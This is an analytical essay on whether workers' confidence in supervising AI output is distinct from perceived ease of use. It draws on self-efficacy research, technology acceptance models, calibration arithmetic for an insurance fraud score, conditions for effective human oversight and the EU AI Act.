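# Workers' confidence in supervising AI and perceived ease of use: whether they differ and what each predicts

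## Self-efficacy, perceived ease of use and appropriate reliance

Perceived ease of use is the belief that using a particular system would take little effort. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular kind of task. Researchers who study why employees take up new software have measured both for decades. AI output can be wrong in ways that are hard to see, so workers who use AI tools also have to decide when to trust it. Several researchers argue that confidence in one's ability to interpret uncertain output, and to tell when to check or override it, is a separate belief. Others expect such confidence to matter only because it makes a system seem easier to use. A third group holds that the accuracy of this confidence matters more than its level.

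For example, an insurance claims handler decides whether the company pays a claim or sends it to investigators. Software first scores each claim by estimating the probability that it is fraudulent. The handler may find the software effortless to use because the score appears next to the claim, but may or may not be able to recognise a score that is badly wrong.

### Self-efficacy

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the concept of self-efficacy, described it in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (1982) as a judgment of "how well one can execute courses of action" in future situations. Self-efficacy is separate from skill. A 1986 definition by Bandura, reproduced in Lancaster University's *Self-efficacy*, concerns "what one can do with whatever skills one possesses". Two handlers with the same training and record can therefore differ in self-efficacy, and either may be mistaken.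 On Bandura's account, these judgments influence which tasks people take on, how much effort they put in and how long they persist when things go badly, whether or not the judgments are accurate.

Bandura opposed measuring self-efficacy with one all-purpose test of confidence. He recommended presenting people with tasks of rising difficulty in a single domain and asking which ones they think they can do and how sure they are. For the handler, an easy task might be spotting a duplicate invoice, and a hard one might be spotting a forged medical report on a claim that the software has scored as safe. Someone could be certain about the first and unsure about the second, and a general question about confidence would miss that difference.

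Experiments provide evidence that self-efficacy affects behaviour. Bandura and colleagues raised the self-efficacy of people with phobias to a low, medium or high level by having them master progressively more threatening tasks. Participants with higher self-efficacy then managed more in a test of coping. Mastering tasks also builds skill, so in a further experiment participants only watched someone else cope. Again, those whose self-efficacy rose more did more. This is a stronger test, but it does not isolate the belief completely, because people can also pick up techniques by watching. The setting also somewhat favours the theory, because a person approaching a feared object finds out at once how it went, whereas a claims handler may never learn that a claim they approved was fraudulent.

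High self-efficacy can reduce effort when a task seems easy. Bandura cites research by Salomon on children learning from different media. Children who thought themselves capable learners worked hard and learned well from media they considered difficult, but they put in less effort and learned poorly from media they considered easy. Bandura concluded that some uncertainty helps people prepare, even though self-doubt hinders them when they use a skill they already have.

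Compeau and Higgins (1995), in *Computer Self-Efficacy*, applied the concept to office computing. Computer self-efficacy is the belief that one can get a job done using a computer. They surveyed Canadian managers and professionals to develop and validate a measure of it. According to Learning Lab's *Computer Self-Efficacy Measure*, the questionnaire has ten items, each with a yes/no answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. A later paper, *The Evolving Relationship Between General and Specific Computer Self-Efficacy*, separates a general belief about computers from beliefs about particular computing tasks, and proposes that the general belief strongly predicts the specific ones people form later.

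AI self-efficacy, like computer self-efficacy, is a belief about one's own ability, in this case the ability to use AI successfully for one's tasks. Most current questionnaires measure it in this broad form. The argument about supervision concerns a narrower belief, which can be called oversight self-efficacy: the belief that one can interpret uncertain AI output and judge when to accept, check or override it. A claims handler who feels sure of clearing the day's claims with the software, but doubts that they would notice a wrong score, has high AI self-efficacy and low oversight self-efficacy.

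### Perceived ease of use

The standard definition and questionnaire for perceived ease of use come from Davis (1989), *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Davis built one six-item scale for perceived ease of use, the belief that using a system would be free of effort, and another for perceived usefulness, the belief that the system would improve one's job performance. Both scales gave highly consistent results in two studies with 152 users and four programs.

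Ease of use is a belief about a system, while self-efficacy is a belief about oneself. *Determinants of Perceived Ease of Use* (Venkatesh, 2000) makes roughly this distinction between people's view of how easy a particular system is and their computer self-efficacy, a trait they have before they use it. If the insurer replaces its fraud software with a better-designed product, the handler's rating of ease should change quickly, but their general confidence with computers is less likely to change.

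The two beliefs can still be correlated. People who are confident with computers tend to expect a new program to be easy to use, and finding it easy may raise their confidence. So a difference in definition is weak evidence that workers hold two distinct beliefs, or that a questionnaire could measure them separately.

### TAM and UTAUT

Davis's technology acceptance model (TAM) explains who will use a system by two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Both shape a person's intention to use the system, and intention leads to use. Ease of use affects intention directly and also makes a system seem more useful. Other influences, such as the system's design, work through these two beliefs. In Davis's data, usefulness was more strongly related to use, correlating at 0.63 with current use and 0.85 with predicted future use, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for ease of use (0 means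 no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), Davis and two co-authors followed users for 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intentions (the differences between people), while ease of use had a small effect that faded. Venkatesh and Bala (2008), in *Technology Acceptance Model 3 and a Research Agenda on Interventions*, report that the model usually explains about 40% of the variance in intention and use.

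*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged eight competing models, including TAM, into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). UTAUT has four main determinants of intention and use. Performance expectancy is close to perceived usefulness, effort expectancy is close to perceived ease of use, and social influence is the belief that people who matter think one should use the system. These three affect intention. The fourth, facilitating conditions, is the belief that the organisation provides the support and equipment needed, and it affects use directly. Four moderators change the strength of these effects: gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary. UTAUT leaves out self-efficacy as a direct influence on intention. In data from four organisations over six months, the eight older models explained between 17% and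 53% of the variance in intentions and UTAUT explained 69%, with a similar result in two further organisations. Some of that gain probably comes from the moderators rather than from better core beliefs, since including gender alone raised the variance TAM explained from about 35% to 52%.

Both models explain adoption, meaning whether people start and keep using a tool, not how well they use it. Even for adoption, a model can predict intention well without predicting behaviour well. Venkatesh and colleagues found that intention, together with a measure of perceived control, explained between 35% and 39% of the variance in later use. If adoption is the standard, a handler who opens the fraud software every morning and agrees with whatever it shows counts as a complete success. That standard is reasonable for a word processor, because the writer can see what is on the page, but much less reasonable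 for a tool that gives verdicts.

### Probabilistic output and calibration

Output is probabilistic if it may be wrong and may vary between runs, whether or not it comes with a probability. The fraud score includes a probability, but a language model's written summary of the same claim usually does not, and a second request might produce a summary that stresses different facts. When reading a summary without a probability, the handler has to estimate how likely an error is.

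Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If the software is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 claims it gives a 30% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. Likewise, a well-calibrated handler who reports being 90% sure across many decisions is right on about 90% of them. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a handler who is right only 60% of the time is still well calibrated if they report being 60% sure.

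Calibrated oversight means checking AI output more where an error is likelier or costlier, and less elsewhere. If a check reliably uncovers fraud, it is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *L* is the loss from paying a fraudulent claim, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $50 of the handler's time and the software gives two claims a 5% probability of fraud. The expected loss is $30 on a $600 claim, which the handler should pay unchecked, and $2,000 on a $40,000 claim, which the handler should check.

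How well this works depends on how accurate the score is. If claims scored at 5% are actually fraudulent 15% of the time, the expected loss on the small claim is $90 and skipping the check was a mistake. Few handlers will do this arithmetic for each claim, and they also have to weigh the harm of accusing an honest customer. But oversight self-efficacy is about confidence in making such judgments, which the definition of ease of use doesn't mention.

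### Counting appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires knowing what the worker would have decided alone. So suppose a claims handler first judges each claim as fraudulent or genuine, then sees the AI's verdict, then makes a final decision. Investigators later establish which claims were fraudulent. The handler's first judgment differs from the AI's verdict on 40 claims. Since each claim is either fraudulent or genuine, exactly one of the two is right each time.

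| Who was right at first | Claims | Handler switches | Handler holds firm | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| The handler | 15 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 29 | 11 | 26 |

The handler decided 26 of the 40 claims correctly, one more than if they had always followed the AI. Never following it would have given 15 correct decisions, and perfect reliance would have given 40. Of the handler's 14 errors, 5 came from rejecting good advice and 9 from accepting bad advice. The handler therefore followed good advice 80% of the time (20 of 25) but resisted bad advice only 40% of the time (6 of 15). Both rates are needed to assess reliance, because a handler who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

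The acceptance rate is often the easiest figure to pull from a system's logs, but it doesn't show whether a handler switched on the right claims. This handler switched to the AI's answer on 29 of the 40 claims, or 72.5%. A second handler could have the same rate by switching on all 25 claims where the AI was right and 4 where it was wrong, and would finish with 36 correct. A third could have it by switching on 14 of the 25 and all 15 of the others, and would finish with 14 correct, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Moving one switch from a claim where the AI was wrong to one where it was right adds two correct answers without changing the rate.

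The agreement rate is even less informative when it includes claims on which the handler and the AI agreed from the start. If the 40 disagreements came from a batch of 200 claims, and the handler kept the shared answer on the other 160, their final decisions would match the AI's on 189 of 200. That rate of almost 95% would not justify a manager in either suspecting rubber-stamping or being pleased that staff had embraced the tool. If the AI had been right on 38 of the 40 disputed claims, for example, accepting nearly all of its answers would have been the correct policy.

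### Four questions

Four questions determine whether to include confidence in supervising AI alongside perceived ease of use, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

1. Do the two beliefs differ in meaning? This is a matter of argument about what supervising AI involves, and whether existing concepts already cover it.
2. Do they separate statistically? Two questionnaires can have different names and still measure much the same thing. Evidence that they measure different things is called discriminant validity.
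3. Does confidence add to the prediction of adoption once ease of use is held constant? What one measure predicts after another has been taken into account is its incremental prediction.
4. Does confidence predict appropriate reliance? A confident handler might hold firm on more of the 15 claims where they were right, or on more of the 25 where they were wrong.

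## The case that supervising AI takes a separate kind of confidence

The argument for oversight self-efficacy starts with the software people used when researchers built TAM and UTAUT. A word processor responds to the same command in the same way each time, so a person who has learned the commands knows what to expect. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, point out that acceptance theory dates from technologies with "deterministic outputs". Generative AI sometimes gives unreliable results, so users have to verify them. Schuetz and Venkatesh (2020), in *The Rise of Human Machines*, had already argued more broadly that AI-driven systems challenge five assumptions about how people use information technology, including that a system is reliable and that its workings are transparent. In their view, this limits how far existing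 research applies to such systems. Venkatesh was the lead author of UTAUT, so the criticism comes partly from within acceptance research.

AI differs from older software in degree, since offices were using sales forecasts and credit scores long before generative AI. Venkatesh (2021), in *Adoption and Use of AI Tools*, likens AI tools that advise employees to earlier decision support tools, though with harder problems to solve. Unpredictability is also not quite the right thing to focus on, because the insurer's fraud software may give the same claim the same score every time and still be wrong.

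Whether the user can see an error matters more. A writer using a word processor usually can, but a fraud score of 30% looks the same whether it is accurate or far off, and a summary that omits the one suspicious date in a claim reads as smoothly as a complete one. Venkatesh lists four features of AI models that may put employees off: users can't see how the model works, it makes errors, it takes time to learn, and it may be biased. Together, these create uncertainty that Venkatesh says users must "embrace and/or tolerate".

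The case for a separate kind of confidence is that supervising AI takes more than tolerating its errors. If errors are hard to see, a claims handler has to judge each result, which requires some idea of how often the software is wrong about that kind of claim and how serious a mistake would be. Learning to operate the software doesn't teach either, so a tool can be easy to use but hard to supervise. Bandura tied self-efficacy to particular tasks, so a handler could be confident about either operating the tool or supervising it, yet doubtful about the other.

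That last step is the weakest. A handler who has never heard about a fraud they missed may have no view about their ability to catch one, and may answer questions about it based on their general comfort with the software.

### A fraud score that overstates the risk

Suppose an investigation costs the insurer €200 and, if the claim is fraudulent, always recovers the €1,000 at stake. By the earlier rule, investigating pays when *p* × €1,000 exceeds €200, so the chance of fraud must be above 20%.

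The software gives a claim a 30% chance of fraud, but only 12% of claims with that score prove fraudulent, according to the insurer's records.

| | If the score is taken at face value | At the actual fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud | 30% | 12% |
| Expected recovery | €300 | €120 |
| Cost of investigating | €200 | €200 |
| Expected result | €100 gain | €80 loss |

Across 100 such claims, the insurer would spend €20,000 on investigations and recover €12,000. The handler should pay these claims without investigating, unless something else about a claim looks suspicious.

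Sending a claim to investigators and paying it each take one click, so a handler who always makes the wrong choice has no reason to rate the software as harder to use than one who always makes the right choice. A better screen layout could save both of them effort, but neither would learn from it that the true figure is 12% when the software shows 30%.

To choose well, the handler has to know that the score and the real fraud rate can differ, estimate the gap, and adjust the threshold. If the software overstated every risk by a factor of 2.5, the handler could simply investigate only claims that score above 50%. Real errors are unlikely to be so regular. The same software might give a score of 10% to a type of claim that is fraudulent 25% of the time. Investigating those claims would gain €50 each on average, although the score implies a loss of €100.

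The handler is also more likely to discover one of these errors than the other. If the insurer investigates every claim that scores 30%, the handler can see that most of them are honest and may start to discount the score. Nobody investigates the claims that score 10%, so the frauds among them go unnoticed and the handler keeps trusting low scores. Experience alone may therefore make handlers more confident about supervising the software without making them much better at it. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that little research has examined the effects of well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores on people's decisions.

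### Akben and Dong's definition

Akben and Dong (2025), in *A Paradox of Fit*, include judgment in their definition of AI self-efficacy. They start with the usual broad definition, then argue that generative AI may need a more specific one, because its output varies in quality and users may have to keep deciding when to "trust, refine, or override" it. They define this more specific self-efficacy as confidence that one can bring generative AI into one's core work through "skillful prompting, critical evaluation, and sound judgment about its appropriate application", which they say goes beyond operating the tool.

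Akben and Dong distinguish AI self-efficacy from computer self-efficacy, which they consider too broad, and from perceived usefulness, since an employee may think AI is helpful and still doubt that they personally can get that help from it. They don't draw the same contrast with perceived ease of use, but one of their examples suggests how the two might differ. An administrative assistant sets up an AI scheduling tool, which then books appointments, sends reminders and resolves conflicts without further help. The tool is very easy to use, but the assistant gets almost no practice, and Akben and Dong, following Bandura, think confidence grows mainly from mastering a task. On their account, very easy tools could leave people with little AI self-efficacy. Their surveys did find lower AI self-efficacy in both very simple and very complex jobs than in moderately complex ones.

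Another of their examples shows that the definition combines beliefs that can differ in strength. A hospital executive asks AI for a strategy to deal with new regulations and gets generic advice that ignores the hospital's constraints and internal politics. After several failures, the executive concludes that AI can't do this work. Akben and Dong expect the executive's AI self-efficacy to fall, though they grant that the judgment may be accurate. But recognising that plausible advice is useless is a large part of supervising AI. The executive could doubt that they can get good strategies out of AI, yet be quite sure that they can tell when a strategy is bad. Oversight self-efficacy is only the second belief. A questionnaire that averaged answers about prompting, evaluation and getting useful results would give the executive a middling score and hide the difference.

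Costa and two co-authors start from the same contrast between predictable and unpredictable output but reach a different conclusion. In their view, generative AI requires AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to evaluate output, recognise a tool's limits and verify what needs verifying. Having this literacy doesn't depend on believing one has it, so a handler might understand calibration well and still lack the confidence to overrule a score.

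Costa and colleagues also define ease of use more broadly than Davis did. They include the effort of interpreting output, writing prompts and fitting the tool into one's work. By their definition, a tool whose output is hard to interpret is not easy to use, so the contrast between easy operation and hard supervision disappears.

This challenge is serious because interpreting the score is arguably part of using the software. But even the wider definition concerns effort, and people can avoid effort by doing a task badly. A handler who accepts every score will truthfully report that interpreting scores takes no effort. Costa and colleagues' framework allows for this problem. They propose that ease of use increases how much people use AI, while literacy leads to responsible use, and they count frequent use without verification as overreliance. They present these ideas as propositions for future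 research and offer no data to test them.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, a computer scientist, worked with colleagues in psychology, law and philosophy on the question of when human oversight reduces risk. Their answer, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out in detail, is that the person responsible must meet four conditions:

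- *Causal power*: they can change the outcome. A handler whose manager reverses every decision to overrule the software lacks it.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. They don't need perfect knowledge. A handler who takes the 30% score at face value falls short here.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on an action and carry it through. Severe tiredness can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
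- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly. A handler who cares only about clearing the queue does not meet this condition.

These conditions support the view that supervising a system differs from operating it. Sterz and colleagues assume that overseers already have basic knowledge, such as how to use a computer or what a stop button is. Their epistemic access condition requires further knowledge, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would happen if they stepped in.

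However, confidence is not one of the four conditions. Neither is competence, which Sterz and colleagues think helps by making people more likely to meet them. Defenders of oversight self-efficacy would have to argue that confidence helps in a similar way, and one of the paper's examples suggests how. Overseers who have to file a report after overriding a system, and who think they could not explain their decision well, may let the output stand. A handler could have good grounds for doubting a score but lack the confidence to defend that doubt, and so pay out anyway. Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence of the opposite problem, that people with too much confidence in their own abilities override accurate output.

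### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also treats supervision as more than operation. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The fourth paragraph of the article lists what overseers should be able to do:

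- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor how it works;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Pressing a stop button is part of operating the system, but most of the rest depends on understanding and judgment. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article covers whether these people feel confident.

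Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed many parts of the Act in July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time (recital 40). For the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws, it is now 2 August 2028. Article 14 is not in the article-by-article list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so its wording stays the same. However, the European Commission will be able to limit Article 14 and related requirements for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

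The insurer in the example may never have to comply with Article 14, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention scoring claims for fraud.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader, because it covers organisations that provide or use AI systems of any kind. It has applied since 2 February 2025. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), it originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The new text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. Legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies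 in particular.

An insurer could therefore probably meet Article 4 by offering its handlers suitable training, even if some of them still accepted a 30% score without question. The Act is good evidence that legislators think supervising AI takes its own knowledge and skills, but not that workers hold a separate belief about their ability to do it.

### Could workers learn checking as a procedure?

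Someone might object that the insurer can simply tell handlers what to do. If its analysts find that the software overstates every risk by a factor of 2.5, they can tell handlers to investigate only claims that score above 50%. Handlers can follow this rule without knowing what calibration is. For written summaries, the insurer could supply a checklist that has handlers compare every date and amount with the original documents. An even better fix would be for the developers to correct the score so that the screen shows 12%. Checking would then be another operation to learn, like finding the right menu, and a question about how much effort the software takes might cover it well enough.

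This objection seems right for a stable tool with a known pattern of errors. But a procedure depends on the cases its writers had in mind. Somebody has to notice that the 50% threshold is out of date when fraudsters change their methods or the insurer installs a new version of the software. A checklist of dates and amounts would also not reveal that a summary with correct figures had left out a witness who contradicts the claimant.

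Checking everything is a procedure that never goes out of date, but it can take a great deal of time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science supervised an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often went through every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases and using their understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it should not have awarded.

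Those approaches are closer to calibrated oversight because they focus on where errors are likely or matter most. But the workshops recorded what participants did and how they felt about it, so they don't show that selective checking caught more errors. The time limit also made it hard for anyone to check everything properly.

The insurer can also teach people where to look, to some extent. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with system errors helped people spot them later, so the line between following a procedure and exercising judgment is not sharp. But a fixed procedure covers less when the cases are more varied and the tool changes more often. A separate measure of oversight self-efficacy is therefore more likely to be useful for a language model that summarises all kinds of claims than for a fraud score with a long track record.

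Confidence would still matter even with a perfect procedure, because people can doubt their ability to follow it. But computer self-efficacy already covers roughly that kind of doubt, so if checking were wholly procedural, the existing concepts might be enough. The case for a new concept depends on the part of the work that instructions don't cover.

### Time, authority and job design

Another objection is that workers may supervise AI badly because they have too little time, no real authority or a tedious job, however confident they are. Sterz and colleagues discuss several such obstacles. An overseer with only seconds to react to a warning may not be able to work out what is happening. A manager who has to keep a hiring system fair while also inviting only the best candidates may find that the two roles conflict. People who supervise a reliable system have good reason to attend to other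 tasks, which makes them more likely to miss a rare failure. Faas and colleagues found that participants wanted a clear understanding of their role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers.

UTAUT already covers some of this under facilitating conditions, the belief that the organisation provides enough support. If a handler has 90 seconds per claim and reports that they can't tell when a score is wrong, they may be describing the workload accurately. Raising that handler's confidence would not help and might do harm.

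Those who argue that supervising AI takes a separate kind of confidence can accept the objection that confidence is not enough for good oversight. Good conditions are not enough either. If the insurer gave handlers an hour per claim and full authority to overrule the software, those who took the 30% score at face value would still waste money on investigations. Handlers with the same workload and authority can also differ in how sure they are of their judgment, and a measure of oversight self-efficacy should capture that difference. To do so, its questions would have to specify the conditions. "How sure are you that you could spot a wrong score with five minutes per claim?" is better than a question that leaves each handler to imagine their own working day.

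Job design also provides some of the clearest evidence that making a tool pleasant to use and making it easy to supervise are different aims. People who see an AI's answer before judging a case tend to be influenced by it. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that making people think through a case themselves before deciding partly counters this effect, but also makes them less willing to accept the system. An insurer that hid the fraud score until the handler had made a first judgment might therefore get better decisions but lower ratings for ease of use. It could also tell handlers how each investigation ended and send a random sample of low-scoring claims to investigators. Handlers would then learn about frauds that the software had scored as safe, and would have better evidence on which to base their confidence.

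## The case that self-efficacy works through perceived ease of use

The first rival view, which comes from acceptance research, is that self-efficacy affects people's intention to use a system only by changing how easy the system seems. On this view, self-efficacy and perceived ease of use are still two separate beliefs. A claims handler who is confident with computers expects the fraud software to be easy, and intends to use it partly for that reason. If two handlers find the software equally easy and equally useful, the more confident one should be no keener to use it. Venkatesh and colleagues built this view into UTAUT, their model of technology acceptance, predicting that computer self-efficacy would have "no direct effect on intention above and beyond effort expectancy", which is UTAUT's term for perceived ease of use.

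If confidence in supervising AI also affects adoption only through perceived ease of use, an insurer can predict which claims handlers will adopt a tool by asking how easy they find it to use, without measuring their self-efficacy.

### Mediation

Statisticians call this pattern mediation. In the model, self-efficacy affects ease of use, which in turn affects intention. Self-efficacy may also affect intention directly. If that direct effect is zero, ease of use fully mediates the effect of self-efficacy. If all three effects are present, the mediation is partial. In TAM, ease of use also affects intention through usefulness.

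Venkatesh and Bala surveyed 156 employees in four organisations to estimate an extended model called TAM3. Just after training, the coefficients were 0.35 from self-efficacy to ease of use, 0.24 from ease of use to intention, 0.22 from ease of use to usefulness, and 0.55 from usefulness to intention. Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives an indirect effect of 0.35 × (0.24 + 0.22 × 0.55), or about 0.13. Through these routes, an employee with self-efficacy one standard deviation above average would have an intention about 0.13 standard deviations above average, which is a small difference.

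Self-efficacy had almost no effect on usefulness in this model once the other beliefs were included. Venkatesh and Bala had predicted this, reasoning that control over a system doesn't guarantee that it will improve one's work.

### Anchoring and adjustment

General confidence with computers could shape opinions of a particular program through anchoring and adjustment. When people lack specific information, they start from what they already believe (the anchor) and revise it as they learn more. A handler who has never opened the fraud software can only judge it by their general beliefs about computers. After a month of use, they can also draw on their experience with the software to revise that judgment.

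Venkatesh and Davis (1996), in *A model of the antecedents of perceived ease of use*, tested this idea in three experiments with 108 people and six systems. General computer self-efficacy influenced how easy people thought a system was both before and after they had used it. Objective usability, the effort a system actually takes, influenced their perceptions only after they had used it. Venkatesh and Davis concluded that staff may reject a system because their self-efficacy is low, in which case training could achieve more than a better interface.

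Venkatesh then tested the idea in three workplaces where employees could choose whether to use a new system: an electronics retailer with a new help desk system, an estate agency with a new property database, and a financial firm with new payroll software. The 246 employees answered questionnaires after training, one month later and three months later. Venkatesh expected four general beliefs to act as anchors: computer self-efficacy, confidence that support would be available, playfulness with computers, and anxiety about them. Venkatesh also expected enjoyment of the system and its objective usability to have an effect as employees gained experience. Venkatesh measured objective usability by comparing the time each employee took over a set of tasks with the time an expert took.

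Just after training, only the anchors predicted perceived ease of use, and they explained 40% of the variance. At the later measurements, enjoyment and usability also predicted it, and the model explained up to 60%. But even after three months, self-efficacy and confidence in support were stronger predictors than anything people had learned from the system itself.

Venkatesh suggests several reasons: three months may be too short, or people may have given their own experience too little weight. The systems may also have behaved much as people expected, leaving little to adjust. If so, general confidence could be a poorer guide to AI tools, which behave less like familiar software. But people adjust only to what they notice, so a handler who never learns about missed frauds has no reason to revise a first impression.

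Venkatesh tested for full mediation by adding direct paths from self-efficacy and the other beliefs to intention. None had an effect, according to the paper, which omits the detailed results for lack of space.

### The UTAUT test

Venkatesh and colleagues had data on 215 employees in four organisations, again from just after training, one month later and three months later. They first tested eight older models, including one based on Bandura's work that contains self-efficacy but not ease of use. In that model, self-efficacy predicted intention just after training, with a coefficient of 0.20 where use was voluntary and 0.19 where it was compulsory. At one month the coefficient was still 0.21 where use was compulsory but close to zero where it was voluntary, and by three months it was close to zero in both.

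Venkatesh and colleagues suspected that self-efficacy was a proxy for the missing belief about effort. The two had correlations of 0.33, 0.35 and 0.30 at the three measurements, which are low enough to suggest that the questionnaires were not measuring the same thing. When they included both in UTAUT, self-efficacy had no significant effect on intention, as they had predicted. They then dropped it, along with anxiety and attitude, and estimated the model again. They published only the second set of estimates, so the paper does not report the coefficient for self-efficacy.

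A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Venkatesh and colleagues calculated that their test had a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but a less than 50% chance of detecting a small one, so they advise interpreting the result with caution. The result is good evidence against a medium or large direct effect of computer self-efficacy, but weak evidence against a small one.

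The many later studies of UTAUT settle this less than their number suggests. In *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, Blut, Chong and colleagues, including Venkatesh, combined results from 1,935 samples and still concluded that researchers had not replicated the theory sufficiently or suitably, because most had departed from its original form. Researchers who apply UTAUT as published also don't need to measure self-efficacy, since the model leaves it out.

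### Estimating the missing coefficient

The published correlations make it possible to estimate the direct effect. An ordinary regression that holds usefulness and ease of use constant gives these coefficients for self-efficacy as a predictor of intention:

| Sample | After training | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, estate agency and financial firm (246 people) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
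| First UTAUT sample, four organisations (215 people) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Second UTAUT sample, two organisations (133 people) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| TAM3 sample, four organisations (156 people) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

All twelve coefficients are positive. The first two in the top row and the last in the bottom row are statistically significant by the usual standard, while the rest are too small to distinguish from zero in a single sample. The top row is hard to reconcile with Venkatesh's report of no direct effects.

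These are rough estimates. The researchers used a different statistical method, and their models included other beliefs, such as confidence in the company's support, which could account for some of what is left over. The three figures in each row also come from the same people, so they are not independent. Even so, the pattern fits a small direct effect of about 0.1 better than no effect. An effect that small may not justify a longer questionnaire for someone who wants to predict adoption of ordinary office software.

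### Ease of use matters less with experience

Ease of use became a weaker predictor of intention as people got used to a system. In the first UTAUT sample, before allowing for age, gender and the other moderators, its coefficient fell from 0.20 after training to 0.08 at one month and 0.09 at three months. Only the first coefficient was significant. Venkatesh and Bala found a similar fall, from 0.24 to 0.17 and then 0.05. They attribute this to difficulty mattering less once people have learned the procedures. However, Venkatesh's study of three workplaces found that ease of use affected intention at all three measurements.

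If the link between ease of use and intention weakens, self-efficacy has less influence through it. The route through usefulness partly offsets this, since the effect of ease of use on usefulness grew from 0.22 to 0.33 in the TAM3 sample. But the effect of self-efficacy on ease of use fell slightly, to 0.28. At three months the indirect effect was therefore 0.28 × (0.05 + 0.33 × 0.57), or about 0.07, roughly half of what it had been after training. By then the estimated direct effect in the same sample was 0.16. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different calculations, but it gives little support to the idea that self-efficacy works entirely through ease of use in the long run.

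Defenders of this view can reply that self-efficacy has little influence on experienced users, whether through perceived ease of use or otherwise. That may well be true of payroll software, which people learn once and then use without much thought. But supervising a fraud score requires a new judgment on each claim, so confidence in that judgment could still affect behaviour long after the software has become easy to operate.

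### Counting verification as effort

People who hold this view can extend it to AI by adopting Costa and colleagues' broader definition of ease of use, which counts interpreting output as effort. This fits the original idea, since Venkatesh's questionnaire asked whether using the system took a lot of "mental effort". Venkatesh also expected people to consider their own knowledge and the help available when they judged how easy a system was.

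On this reading, a handler who doubts they can interpret a fraud score expects slow, tiring checks on every claim, so they rate the software as hard to use and avoid it where they can. A more confident handler expects a quick look at the documents to be enough, finds the software easy and uses it. Oversight self-efficacy would be a real belief, but it would affect use through perceived ease of use, as computer self-efficacy does. *The Evolving Relationship Between General and Specific Computer Self-Efficacy* offers some support for this, because it also covers task-specific beliefs and still treats self-efficacy as a source of perceived effort.

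Researchers could test this by asking handlers how much effort it takes to check the software's output, how confident they are in their checks, and whether they intend to keep using the software. If confidence no longer predicted intention once the researchers accounted for the effort of checking, the result would support the extended view. Recent studies of AI tools have begun to test whether confidence affects adoption through perceived ease of use.

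Such a test would need careful wording. "Checking this tool's output takes me little time" is about effort, but "I find it easy to tell when the output is wrong" is close to a question about ability. If researchers counted the second item as ease of use, their measure of ease would include the self-efficacy they wanted to compare it with, and they would almost certainly find mediation. The UTAUT scale for effort expectancy already has a similar item, which asks people whether it would be easy for them to become skilful at using the system.

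Confidence might also make checking seem harder. A handler who is sure they can catch errors may go looking for them, and so report more effort than a colleague who accepts every score. The extended view assumes the opposite, that confident people find checking easier. Across a whole department, the two effects could cancel out, and a study might then find no link between oversight self-efficacy and ease of use even though confidence was changing how people worked.

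Confidence could also make the tool seem more useful without making it seem easier to use. A handler who trusts their ability to spot bad scores can use the good ones and ignore the rest, while someone who can't tell them apart may see little point in having scores. Venkatesh and Bala expected no such link, reasoning that control over a system doesn't make it better at the job. That is convincing for payroll software, which calculates the same wages whoever operates it, but less so for a tool whose value depends on the user catching its mistakes. TAM could accommodate such a link, but the claim that self-efficacy works only through ease of use would then be wrong.

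### What the studies measured

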